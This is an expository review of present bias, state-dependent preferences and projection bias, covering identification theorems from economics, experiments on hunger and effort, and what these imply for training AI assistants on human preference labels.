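# Present-Biased and State-Dependent Preferences in Learning from Human Feedback

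## Two explanations of a changed choice, and how assistants learn from preferences

People often choose one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. Economists have two main explanations. One is present bias, the extra weight people put on immediate costs and benefits. The other is state-dependent preference, in which a person's ranking of the options changes with their condition or surroundings, such as hunger, fatigue, mood or weather. An observer who sees only the choices can rarely tell which explanation applies. This now matters in practice because companies train AI assistants partly on people's choices between answers, and such a choice shows what someone preferred at one moment but not why.

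A student has an essay due the next day. At breakfast he decides to write it himself and to ask an AI assistant only for hints, such as a gap in his argument or a source worth reading. At 11 p.m. he has written two paragraphs, and he asks for finished text. The assistant's app shows him two answers side by side, one with hints and one with a complete draft, and he marks the draft as better. His decision at breakfast was an advance choice, made before its consequences arrived, and his decision at 11 p.m. was an immediate choice. Present bias would explain the change, since the effort of writing was still in the future at breakfast but is immediate at 11 p.m. Fatigue would also explain it, since writing the same page takes him more effort after a long day.

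### Present bias

Economists usually write present bias in a form that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson took up in the 1990s. A person looking ahead from any given moment values a course of action at

u(now) + β·(δu(next) + δ²u(after) + ...)

Here u is utility, a number for how good or bad a period is for the person living through it. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience. It is usually a little below 1 and reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion. The factor β applies once to all future periods, and present bias means that β is below 1. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to the standard economic model of discounting, in which the passage of time alone never reverses a ranking.

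*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates the effect with a chore. If asked on 1 February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of it on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April comes, most people would be inclined to wait. In the formula, with δ close enough to 1 to ignore, the February comparison is 7β against 8β, so β cancels and people choose the seven hours. On 1 April the comparison is 7 against 8β, so anyone whose β is below 7/8 puts the work off.

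A low δ alone could not explain this. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) consider someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If that rate held every day, he would give a day one year away a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or about 0.026, and nobody neglects next year that much. They also stress that discounting applies to when a person feels a cost or a benefit, which need not be when money changes hands. The student's effort fits the model well because he feels it while he writes.

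Some invented numbers make his case concrete. Suppose that writing the essay himself teaches him something worth 10, which he enjoys later, and costs him effort worth 8, which he bears on the night. Finished text takes no effort and teaches nothing, so it counts as 0. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1. At breakfast the effort and the learning both lie ahead, and writing comes out at 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, which beats 0. At 11 p.m. the effort is immediate, and the sum becomes 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1. He takes the finished text. (The formula does not settle how long "now" lasts. The example needs it to be shorter than a day.)

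O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish two extremes in what people expect of their later selves. A naive person believes that his later self will share his present preferences, so at breakfast the naive student fully expects to be writing at 11 p.m. A sophisticated person correctly predicts that his preferences will change. In Laibson's (2018) example of smokers, the sophisticate admits that she will not quit next week, though she wishes she would, while the naif says she will, despite years of failing. Between these extremes are partial naifs, who know that they are biased but underestimate by how much. For example, a partial naif might have a true β of 0.7 but plan as if it will be 0.9.

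Foresight changes behaviour even when β is the same. Someone with at least some sophistication has a reason to seek commitment, a step that binds his later self to the earlier choice. At breakfast, the student could set the assistant to refuse full drafts after 9 p.m., but if he were wholly naive, he would see no need. He might also start earlier. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, where a person must do a task exactly once, the sophisticate does it sooner than the naif because he does not count on behaving better tomorrow. Naivety can be very harmful when the task is unpleasant, because even a tiny bias can lead a naive person to put it off day after day, each time sincerely believing that he will do it the next day.

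### State-dependent preferences and projection bias

Economists describe tastes that change with circumstances by writing utility as u(c, s), where c is what the person consumes or does and s is the state he is in. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) uses "state" broadly, to include conditions that come from the person's own past, such as addiction, and from outside, such as peer pressure. In this model, time matters only because the state changes, for example between breakfast and 11 p.m.

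The student could behave the same way without present bias. If his β is 1, and the effort of writing reduces its value to him by 8 when he is rested and by 11 when he is exhausted, then he values writing at 10 − 8 = 2 when rested. When exhausted, he values it at 10 − 11 = −1 and asks for the draft.

There are two possible explanations for why he planned otherwise. The first is that he did not know how the day would go. If he correctly put the chance of exhaustion at one in three, his expected effort was 9, less than the 10 he stood to gain, so his plan made sense. Dropping it on a night when he was exhausted also made sense. Economists call such a person time-consistent because his earlier ranking matches the correct expectation of his later utilities, and only new information or a new state changes his choice. The exhaustion is then a taste shock, a change in what he wants that he did not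 know of in advance and that an observer cannot see.

Or perhaps he knew perfectly well that he would be exhausted and misjudged what that would be like. This is projection bias, the tendency to predict one's future tastes as too close to one's present ones. Loewenstein and colleagues write the prediction as a weighted average:

predicted utility = (1 − α)·u(c, future state) + α·u(c, current state)

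At α = 0 the person predicts his future tastes correctly, and at α = 1 he assumes they will be exactly what they are today. Values in between describe people who foresee the direction of a change in their tastes but underestimate its size, a pattern that Loewenstein and colleagues find across many areas of life. People who plan a summer holiday in winter may pick a destination that is too hot, and hungry diners order too much at the start of a meal. For the student, who is rested at breakfast and sure to be exhausted at night, the predicted effort is 11 − 3α. This falls below 10 when α exceeds one third, so a moderate projection bias is enough to make him form a plan that he will abandon.

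### Why the cause matters

Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, point out that the mistake happens at a different time under each explanation. Under present bias, the person errs when he gives in, so economists usually side with the plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin, for instance, judge welfare by what someone would wish for his future behaviour if he were fully informed, which amounts to setting β to 1. If preferences depend on the state, any error is in the planning, and economists usually side with the later choice because the person making it is the one who lives with the consequences.

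If the student is present-biased, writing is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to him once β is set to 1, and a helpful assistant would give only hints. If he is exhausted, writing is worth −1, and a helpful assistant would hand over the draft. Whether either preference should take priority is disputed. Krügel and Uhl suspect that economists can justify almost any intervention by choosing the label that suits it, since outsiders can seldom see why a choice changed.

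### What it means to identify a preference

Economists say that data identify a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. If several values would fit those data equally well, the quantity is not identified, and a larger sample does not help. Noise is a different problem, because the error it causes shrinks as the sample grows.

Suppose an observer has a record of a thousand evenings like the student's, all at 11 p.m., and finds that he wrote the essay himself on 27 percent of them. A standard statistical model of choice converts that frequency into a difference in value of −1 between writing and taking the finished text. Two accounts of him give exactly this figure:

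β = 0.7 and effort 8: 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1

β = 1 and effort 11: 1 × 10 − 11 = −1

The first student is present-biased and the second is tired. They make the same choices with the same frequencies, so observing another thousand evenings would not help tell them apart. A student with a β of 0.9 and an effort of 10 would fit the data just as well. For that student, writing is worth exactly the effort it takes when β is set to 1, so the usual method of judging welfare favors neither choice. The observer in this example also knows that the learning is worth 10, which she would normally have to guess.

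Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a general version of this for a sophisticated person who chooses repeatedly from a short list of options. For any β and δ the analyst picks, exactly one set of utilities reproduces every choice frequency in the data, once she has fixed the utility of one option at zero. The proof works backwards in time. In the last period no future remains, so the frequencies determine the utilities directly. One period earlier, they determine only the sum of present utility and the discounted value of what follows. The analyst calculates the future part with her chosen β and δ, then subtracts it to get present utility. If she picks a different β, present utility changes to keep the sum the same.

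To learn more, she needs other data or further assumptions. A natural candidate is a revision design, a study that records a person's advance choice and later lets them choose again. But Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that revision designs settle less than economists had thought.

Ordinary purchases raise the same difficulty. People who buy snacks in small packages, at a higher price per gram, may know they are present-biased and be committing themselves to eating less at home. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) suggest that these shoppers may instead predict, each time, that they will not want much, because they are naive about their present bias or misjudge the effect of hunger. O'Donoghue and Rabin worry that economists have become too quick to see present bias in behaviour that has other causes, such as projection bias.

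### Learning from human feedback

Developers of AI assistants collect choice data on a large scale. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers have people compare answers and train a system on the comparisons. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it from early work on control problems to chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has three main steps.

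In the first step, raters compare answers. A rater is anyone who compares or scores an assistant's answers, whether for pay or as a user. The rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the record of that pick is a preference label. Some interfaces also let the rater say how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers who use such scales commonly discard the degree of preference before training and keep only which answer was preferred. A label is also purely relative, since one answer is preferred even when both are wrong or both are right. In the student's case, the record would hold his prompt, the hints, the draft, and his preference for the draft.

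In the second step developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. The usual way to connect scores with labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note, came from the study of contests between players. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

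σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The curve σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. The example of the student's thousand evenings used the same curve. If a draft beats hints in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting lead for the draft is 1.

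Sun and colleagues call the model common and successful in this use, but say it is not obvious why it works so well when raters compare so few of the possible pairs. In its standard form, r depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on the time of day or the rater state, meaning the rater's mood, fatigue, hunger, stress or attention while labeling. Elsewhere in the textbook, Lambert notes that reinforcement learning was developed with fixed rewards, whereas people's preferences drift, and that developers treat labels as independent even when one rater gives many in a row.

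The third step is to train the assistant against the reward model. The assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The method is practical because no person needs to read these answers, but this also means that whatever the reward model learned from the labels carries over into the assistant's behaviour. If raters in the student's position mostly preferred drafts, drafts score higher for prompts like his, and training makes the assistant more likely to write them.

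AI companies collect feedback from both workers and users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data platforms. Many applications offer users thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some occasionally show two answers and ask which is better, although Lambert notes that companies may use these responses only to evaluate models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company may train on chats for which users have sent feedback, for instance through the thumbs buttons.

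A growing share of labels comes from other AI models, which developers instruct to compare answers in place of human raters. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, estimates that an AI label costs less than a cent and a human label one to ten dollars or more. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise but are systematically biased. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI labels they use for their latest models.

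## What theorems say choice data can reveal

A preference label records one choice, whereas a revision design records two from the same person, one made in advance and one made later. Economists have used revision designs to study present bias in choices about snacks, films, unpleasant work and debt repayment, and many have used the results to estimate β, the present-bias parameter. However, Strack and Taubinsky showed that a time-consistent person could also produce nearly every pattern of switching between the two choices.

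### What counts as time-consistent

In their model, a person ranks a finite list of options at time 0, before the consequences arrive, and ranks them again at time 1. In between he may learn something that bears on the choice, such as how hungry or busy he is. His time-0 ranking is fixed, while his time-1 ranking depends on the state he is in by then. The analyst sees the time-0 ranking and the exact probability of every time-1 ranking, but not the states.

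No real study comes close to having such data, which would require endless repetitions with one person, or endless people with identical tastes in identical circumstances. Strack and Taubinsky assume the analyst has this much data because anything she cannot learn from it, she cannot learn from a real study either.

The person is time-consistent if there are utilities u(x, s), one for each option x in each state s, that meet two conditions:

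at time 1, in state s, he ranks x above y exactly when u(x, s) > u(y, s)

at time 0, he ranks x above y exactly when Σ f(s)·u(x, s) > Σ f(s)·u(y, s)

Here f(s) is the probability of state s and Σ sums over all states, so the second condition compares expected utilities. Someone with projection bias fails this condition because he gets the later utilities wrong. Someone who habitually underestimates how long his work will take also fails it. So where revision data cannot reveal inconsistency, they cannot reveal these mistakes either.

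### The theorem

With only two options, a little arithmetic is enough. Suppose that the student with the essay plans every morning to write it himself and does so on 27 percent of nights. On the other 73 percent he takes the finished text. He could be time-consistent if writing is better by some amount a on the nights when he writes, the draft is better by b on the rest, and

0.27a > 0.73b

This holds whenever a is more than about 2.7 times b. His choices show which option he preferred each night but not by how much, so they can't rule out such a ratio. If he wrote on one night in a hundred, a would have to be more than 99 times b, which is hard to believe but still consistent with his choices. Some value of a fits unless he never wrote at all.

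Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem extends this to longer lists of options, provided that the person's time-1 preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and, in every state, he has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. A typical example is choosing what share of a job to do today. A choice between two options is always single-peaked. If the analyst sees his complete time-0 ranking, she can reject time consistency only when he ranks some pair of options one way at time 0 and, with probability one, the opposite way at time 1. Strack and Taubinsky call this a sure direct preference reversal.

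A person plans to do half of a job this week and half next week. An analyst who sees only his preferred split can reject time consistency only if he always revises it in the same direction. If he cuts this week's share on 95 occasions out of 100 but keeps to the plan or does more on the other five, a time-consistent person could have made the same choices. In 2022, Strack and Taubinsky knew of no revision study whose data contained the kind of reversal the theorem requires.

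The analyst often sees only parts of each ranking, so she must also look for contradictions that involve several options. Suppose that at time 1 a person always prefers option 2 to option 1 and option 3 to option 4, while his plan ranked 4 above 2 and 1 above 3. No pair appears at both dates, but together the comparisons rank 3 above 4, 4 above 2, 2 above 1, and 1 above 3, which no set of utilities can satisfy.

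The analyst gains surprisingly little by assuming that utility is concave, meaning that each further unit of a good thing adds less than the one before. The assumption lets her also reject consistency when the plan itself is not single-peaked, but no study has found that pattern either. Firmer knowledge of how strongly people feel would help more. If she assumed that writing on a good night is never worth more than twice what the draft is worth on a bad one, she could reject consistency for the student who writes 27 percent of the time. But she would need evidence other than his choices to defend that limit.

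### How the proof works

The proof treats each assignment of utilities to n options as a point in n-dimensional space. One set of points contains all the utilities that agree with the plan, and another contains all the expected utilities that the time-1 rankings allow. If the two sets share a point, that point fits both the plan and the later choices, so the person could be time-consistent.

The set of utilities that fit the plan and the set that fit the later rankings are both convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two members is also a member. If the sets share no utility, a flat surface (a hyperplane) therefore separates them. The surface has one coefficient for each option, and the coefficients sum to zero because adding the same constant to all utilities changes no ranking. Dividing the positive coefficients by their sum gives the probabilities of one lottery over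 the options, and dividing the negative coefficients by their sum gives those of another. One lottery is better under every utility that fits the plan, and the other is better under every utility that fits the later rankings. This result holds for preferences of any shape.

The last step is to show that, with single-peaked preferences, two single options can replace the lotteries. Strack and Taubinsky look at the option that the person ranked last in his plan. If it beats some other option in every state at time 1, that pair is a sure reversal and the argument ends. Otherwise, they show, one can lower its utility as far as one likes at both dates without changing the expected utility of any other option. If the option's coefficient were not zero, lowering its utility far enough would push points through the surface that is supposed to separate the sets. The coefficient must therefore be zero,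 so they can drop the option and repeat the argument with the remaining ones until they find a sure reversal.

Without single peaks, this last step can fail. Strack and Taubinsky construct a case with six options in which no pair is sure to reverse, but no time-consistent person could have produced the data. In every later state, the person prefers a lottery over three of the options to a lottery over the other three, but the plan ranks the two lotteries the other way. This might matter for a menu of unrelated foods. Even there, the analyst can never reject time consistency if each option is the person's favourite in at least one state. Many standard statistical models of choice assume this by giving every option some chance of being ranked first, so an analyst who adopts one has assumed, before seeing any data, that a time-consistent explanation exists.

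### Snacks

In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20 percent did when the snack arrived and they could choose again. Economists often cite this result as a standard example of time inconsistency.

Strack and Taubinsky reproduce the pattern with people who are entirely consistent. In their example, a person at time 1 feels normal with probability 0.8 and likes the unhealthy snack better by 1. With probability 0.2 he has eaten far too much and likes the healthy snack better by 5. If he does not know in advance which it will be, the expected advantage of the unhealthy snack is

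0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

So he plans to have the healthy snack, and four times out of five he switches.

To match the experiment, they assume that 38 percent of people are in this position, while the other 62 percent already know a week ahead how they will feel. All of the uninformed choose the healthy snack in advance, as do the fifth of the informed who know that they will be full. That makes 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 percent. When the day comes, only the people who are full want the healthy snack, and they are 20 percent of everyone. The switching runs entirely one way, as it mostly did in the experiment: about 30 percent of people abandon the healthy snack and nobody takes it up. (The 2022 text puts the switchers at 38 percent, but a fifth of the uninformed are full on the day and stay with their plan.)

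Few readers will believe this explanation, because it requires a taste for healthy food that is rare, five times as strong as the usual taste for the alternative, and unforeseen by just the right share of people. But it is consistent with the number of people who chose each snack, and if it were true, everyone who switched would have been right to do so.

### Effort

It would be natural to hope that richer data, with a sliding scale in place of two snacks, would at least narrow β down. Strack and Taubinsky's example about work shows that they need not. A person has one unit of work to divide between two sessions. He chooses the share x for the first session in advance, and he can revise it when that session begins. Doing a share x costs him θ₁·x^γ in the first session, and the remaining share costs θ₂·(1 − x)^γ in the second. The exponent γ is above 1, so work gets harder the more of it he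 does at once, and the analyst knows its value. The multipliers θ₁ and θ₂ vary with how tired or busy he is. When he revises, his best split satisfies

(x/(1 − x))^(γ − 1) = β × (expected θ₂)/θ₁

In advance, he plans an even split. On the day, he does an average of 45 percent in the first session, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. These averages are close to those in a real experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger.

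If the two multipliers have the same distribution and he learns both when the first session begins, they cancel out on average. With γ = 2, β is then about 45/55, or 0.82. Economists have usually made this assumption when estimating β from such data. But the analyst does not observe when he learns his costs or how the two costs are related, and other assumptions fit the same data exactly:

| What the person learns about his costs, and when | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
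|---|---|---|
| Costs unrelated and equally variable; he learns both at the first session | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| He knows the first cost in advance and learns the second at the first session | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| He knows the second cost in advance and learns the first at the first session | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Costs unrelated; he learns only the first at the first session | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The second cost is the first times a separate shock; he learns both at the first session | 0.93 | 1.11 |
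| He learns only the first; if it is 1 percent higher, he expects the second to be 1.5 percent higher | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| He learns only the first; if it is 1 percent higher, he expects the second to be 0.5 percent higher | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The table is from the July 2022 working paper. The supplement to Strack and Taubinsky's 2026 article contains the same formulas for every row, and they give the same range.

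Part of the reason is that the shocks are lopsided. In the example, costs follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few very high costs pull the average above the typical cost. Suppose the person knows the second session's cost in advance and only the first session's cost is a surprise. The first session usually turns out easier than the average he planned for, so a time-consistent person would usually do more than half of the work in that session. This person does less than half, which takes strong present bias to explain. If the second session's cost is the surprise instead, the later work usually turns out easier than planned. Then even a time-consistent person would usually put some of the work off, so β can be close to 1, or even above 1, which would mean that he gives extra weight to the future.

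Estimates of β become extreme when a shock to today's cost changes the expected later cost by nearly the same proportion. Even a large shock then barely changes how the person wants to split the work, so the shocks must be enormous to produce the spread in the data, and the correction to β grows with them. As the ratio of the later proportional change to today's approaches one from above, the estimate of β rises without limit, and as it approaches one from below, the estimate falls towards zero.

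### How much tastes vary

These results would matter little if people's tastes hardly changed between the two dates. Any change of plan would then reflect a lasting trait, so someone who gave in to temptation one month should do so again the next. Strack and Taubinsky checked this with two experiments that put the same people through the procedure twice. In a study of food deliveries by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger, the correlation between people's tendency to switch to unhealthier food the first time and the second time was between 0.2 and 0.33. Squaring these correlations shows that stable differences between people can explain 4 to 11 percent of the variation in revisions.

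Across the 80 people in the work experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, the two estimates of each person's β had a correlation of −0.08. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.15, so stable differences explain at most about 2 percent of the variation. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the low correlation, because people's revised splits correlated strongly with their original ones (0.76 and 0.83 in the two rounds). Strack and Taubinsky conclude that taste shocks and new information account for most of the differences in how people revise.

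Present bias could still be common and large despite these low correlations. If everyone had a β of exactly 0.8, everyone would be present-biased, but stable differences between people would explain none of the variation. The low correlations do undermine using one person's change of plan to measure that person's β.

A failure to reject consistency also doesn't prove that people are consistent. When tastes vary a lot, even a strongly present-biased person will sometimes keep to his plan, so his choices pass the test too. Strack and Taubinsky stress that revision studies are still informative. In most of these studies, people switch towards the more immediately gratifying option, and Strack and Taubinsky doubt that coincidence or selective publication explains this. Taste shocks alone could have pushed people either way. They recommend treating the pattern like a correlation, as a reason to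 shift one's beliefs somewhat. They add that a revision design can be a demanding test when there is almost no uncertainty between the two dates.

### Putting a price on the options

The problem arises because the analyst does not know how strongly people prefer one option to another, so measuring that strength can solve it. Strack and Taubinsky prove that the analyst can identify the degree of time inconsistency if she can express the value of the options in terms of another good whose value does not change between the two dates. Money that arrives much later is the obvious candidate.

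Suppose that someone offers to pay the student for an hour of dull transcription at 11 p.m., with the money due in a year, and that a dollar is worth 1 to him when he receives it. The hour costs him 8 when he is rested and 11 when he is exhausted, and he is exhausted on one night in three. At breakfast the work and the money both lie in the future, so β cancels and he asks for the expected cost, $9. At 11 p.m. the work is immediate and the money is not. If his β is 1, he asks for $8 on some nights and $11 on others, and the average is still $9. If his β is 0.9, he asks for 8/0.9 or 11/0.9, and the average is $10. Dividing the breakfast price by the average night price gives

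9/10 = 0.9 = β

His tiredness still changes the price from night to night, but it no longer distorts the estimate, because the breakfast price already accounts for it correctly.

In Strack and Taubinsky's example, a person at time 0 would give up $1 of later money to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. At time 1, he would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack with probability 0.8 and $5 for the healthy one with probability 0.2. On average, the healthy snack is therefore worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to him at time 1, whereas a time-consistent person's average would still be $1. Because he still picks the healthy snack a fifth of the time, his rankings alone would not reveal the inconsistency.

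The method requires that the value of money be separate from the value of the options, and that the analyst know how the value of money rises with the amount. For small sums, she can reasonably treat it as proportional. People must also learn nothing between the two dates that changes what the money is worth to them, which is most plausible when the dates are close together and the payment is far off. An hour of work due in a year could serve in place of money, since little that happens this week will change how hard that hour seems. Large payments to people whose income fluctuates would be a poor choice. Strack and Taubinsky think the conditions plausibly hold in an experiment by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in which people named the amount of work they would do for various later payments.

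Prices show that someone is inconsistent, but they do not fully separate present bias from projection bias. Suppose the student has a β of 1 and is certain to be exhausted at night, but while rested he predicts an effort of 10 when the actual effort will be 11. He will ask for $10 at breakfast and $11 at night. The ratio is 0.91, the same as if he had predicted correctly with a β of 0.91. To tell the two biases apart, the analyst needs to know what he expected or to vary his state at breakfast.

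For people who make a long series of choices, Abbring and colleagues instead look for something that changes what an option will be worth later without changing what it is worth now. For the student, this might be news that next month's exam will count double. Writing tonight takes the same effort as before, so any change in how often he writes reflects the weight he puts on the future. The analyst must again be right that current utility did not change, since a change in it could be mistaken for present bias.

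### When the price moves too

If the value of the later good also changes with the person's state, β is no longer identified, though the data still limit it. Strack and Taubinsky start from the estimate that an analyst would get in each state if she ignored taste shocks altogether. For the student with a β of 0.9, this is 9/8.89 = 1.01 on rested nights and 9/12.22 = 0.74 on exhausted ones. The true value is a kind of average of these:

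1/β = w₁/1.01 + w₂/0.74

If money is worth the same to him every night, the weights w₁ and w₂ are the shares of rested and exhausted nights, and β is 0.9. If money is worth more to him on some nights, those nights get extra weight. The analyst cannot see which nights those are, so any β between 0.74 and 1.01 remains possible.

For the first round of the work experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, Strack and Taubinsky find that β could be anywhere from 0.66 to 1.12, even after they discard the highest and lowest tenths of the individual estimates. This calculation assumes that everyone has the same β, and the range can only grow if people differ.

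### Commitment

Someone who pays to restrict their own later choices seems to reveal that they expect to choose badly. Augenblick and colleagues offered participants such a restriction. Those who wanted it had lower estimates of β, averaging 0.86 in the first round, compared with 0.96 for the others, which suggests some lasting differences between people. But when Strack and Taubinsky calculated the possible values of β for each group separately, they got 0.44 to 1.11 for those who wanted the restriction and 0.73 to 1.13 for those who did not. These ranges allow for both groups to be strongly present-biased, or for neither to be.

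The ambiguity extends beyond this one experiment. Uncertainty about the future makes flexibility valuable, so a present-biased person who knows his weakness may still refuse to commit. The student might want his assistant to refuse full drafts after 9 p.m. on ordinary nights but worry that he will need one when he is ill and the deadline is real. Some people, including those who are time-consistent, accept commitments out of confusion or by mistake. Someone with a β above 1, who gives too much weight to the future, is also time-inconsistent and might want to commit. In principle, then, a person with any β could accept or refuse the offer.

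### When a task gets done

Outside the laboratory, researchers often know only when people did something, such as filing a tax return or paying a fine, and seldom what they had planned. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that timing alone reveals nothing about β if the analyst cannot observe how burdensome people find the task from day to day. Without that information, acting at the last minute is not evidence of present bias, although it looks like procrastination and some researchers have treated it as a sign of present bias.

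A small example conveys the idea. A driver has two days to pay a parking fine and will face a surcharge worth 10 if she misses both. Each day, paying is a hassle of 2, 8 or 12, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent, and she finds out how much of a hassle it is only on the day. She is time-consistent. On the second day she pays if the hassle is below 10, which happens 75 percent of the time. On the first day, waiting has an expected cost of

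0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 = 7

so she pays only if the hassle is 2, which happens 25 percent of the time.

Another driver has a β of 0.8, and her hassle is 1.6, 6.4 or 9.6, with the same probabilities. On the second day she counts the surcharge as only 8, so she pays if the hassle is 1.6 or 6.4, again 75 percent of the time. If she foresees this, her expected cost of waiting on the first day is 6.1, which she counts as 0.8 × 6.1 = 4.88. She therefore pays that day only if the hassle is 1.6, again 25 percent of the time. (If she were naive and expected to pay at 9.6 too, the expected cost would be 6.0 and she would act the same way.) The two drivers behave identically, so an analyst who sees only the payment dates cannot tell which one delays because of present bias and which one is sensibly waiting for an easier day.

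Heidhues and Strack prove that this works for any number of days. In their model, the payoff from doing the task is drawn independently each day from the same distribution. They show that a person who has not yet done the task never becomes less likely to do it as the deadline approaches, whatever her β and δ. Conversely, for any series of completion rates that never falls, any β and δ, and any penalty for missing the deadline, some distribution of payoffs reproduces the series exactly. This holds for both sophisticated and fully naive people. So even an analyst who knows δ cannot narrow β to a range.

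Finding that distribution is the hard part, because changing it changes the value of waiting on every day at once. In an earlier version of the paper, Heidhues and Strack (2019) explain that the problem reduces to a system of linear equations when the person is sophisticated. For a naive person, better payoffs always raise the value she expects from waiting, so a standard theorem about such one-directional relationships guarantees a solution. Neither argument covers people who are partly naive.

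Applied researchers get around the problem by assuming a particular shape for the payoff distribution, and that assumption can determine the answer. Heidhues and Strack simulate a time-consistent person, whose true β is 1, with five days to complete a task and uniformly distributed payoffs. The analyst knows δ and the true mean and variance of the payoffs, and guesses only the shape. Her best estimate of β is 0.82 if she assumes a normal distribution, 0.76 with a logistic distribution, 0.63 or 0.64 with a Laplace distribution, and about 0.57 with an extreme value distribution. Several of these wrong models fit almost perfectly, so she would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

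Adding more deadlines does not seem to make present bias much easier to identify. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, consider a fine with deadlines after 20, 40 and 60 days and a further penalty for missing each one. Completion rates climb towards each deadline and drop just after it, so the earlier proof does not apply. But in their numerical examples, a β of 0.8 produces almost the same daily rates as a β of 1 once they reduce the range of effort costs by about a quarter. With enough data an analyst could tell the two apart, but only by assuming a simple shape for the costs, and in practice the differences are too small to use. People may also forget about the fine. Forgetting can produce patterns that the basic model cannot, so it is easier to detect in theory, but Heffetz and colleagues doubt that real data would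 be good enough.

The timing of tasks also complicates the evidence on commitment. In Heidhues and Strack's model, a person never wants an earlier deadline, no matter how present-biased she is or how well she knows it, because an extra day always gives her another chance at a good payoff. Some studies identify students who know they procrastinate by their willingness to set themselves early deadlines. If the model is right about students' preferences, the students who set early deadlines must expect their circumstances to change during the term, and many who know they procrastinate will set no deadline.

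Prices help here, as they do in revision designs. Heidhues and Strack consider an analyst who also learns, each day, how much a sophisticated person would pay to keep the task open. For someone filing a tax return, this is what she would pay to have another person do it at once. If she is waiting in the hope of an easier day, the value of waiting must fall quickly as the deadline nears, because fewer chances remain; it falls more slowly if she is waiting because she is impatient. In the simulated example, five days of such answers leave β almost entirely undetermined, while twenty days are enough to estimate it closely, provided that the analyst already knows δ.

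## Experiments that vary time and state separately

Experimenters can control the state people are in when they choose, which observers of ordinary life cannot. But a change of state always takes time, as Krügel and Uhl point out. Suppose someone plans after lunch to have a salad the next evening, but then orders a burger. When he orders, he is hungrier than when he made the plan, and the meal is also closer. To separate the effects of state and time, an experimenter can let time pass while keeping people's state the same, or have people in different states choose equally far ahead.

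### Hunger

Read and van Leeuwen (1998) varied both time and state in *Predicting Hunger*. They offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and junk food (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts), and the researchers promised to bring the snack in a week. Half the participants made this advance choice straight after lunch and half late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each half, some knew that the snack would arrive after lunch and others that it would arrive late in the afternoon.

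When the researchers came back, they unexpectedly asked everyone again what they wanted. Many people felt they ought to stick to their first choice, so the researchers told them they could have anything. They showed anyone who was still suspicious a list with only names on it.

Each row below describes 50 people:

| State at the advance choice | State when the snack arrived | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched to junk food | Of the others, switched to fruit |
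|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full | Hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Full | Full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Among people who would be hungry when the snack came, 44 percent of those who were full when choosing picked fruit, compared with 22 percent of those who were hungry when choosing. Present bias cannot explain this difference, because everyone was choosing a week ahead and β cancels out. Under projection bias, hungry people would expect to want next week what they want now, which can explain why fewer of them picked fruit.

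People also took their future hunger into account. On average, expected hunger shifted their advance choices by about 32 percentage points and current hunger by about 19. If these shifts are used as the weights in the projection-bias formula, α is 19/(19 + 32), or about 0.37. This is a rough figure because the formula is about utilities, while the shifts are in shares of people. The data are also too noisy to show that expected hunger had a larger effect than current hunger.

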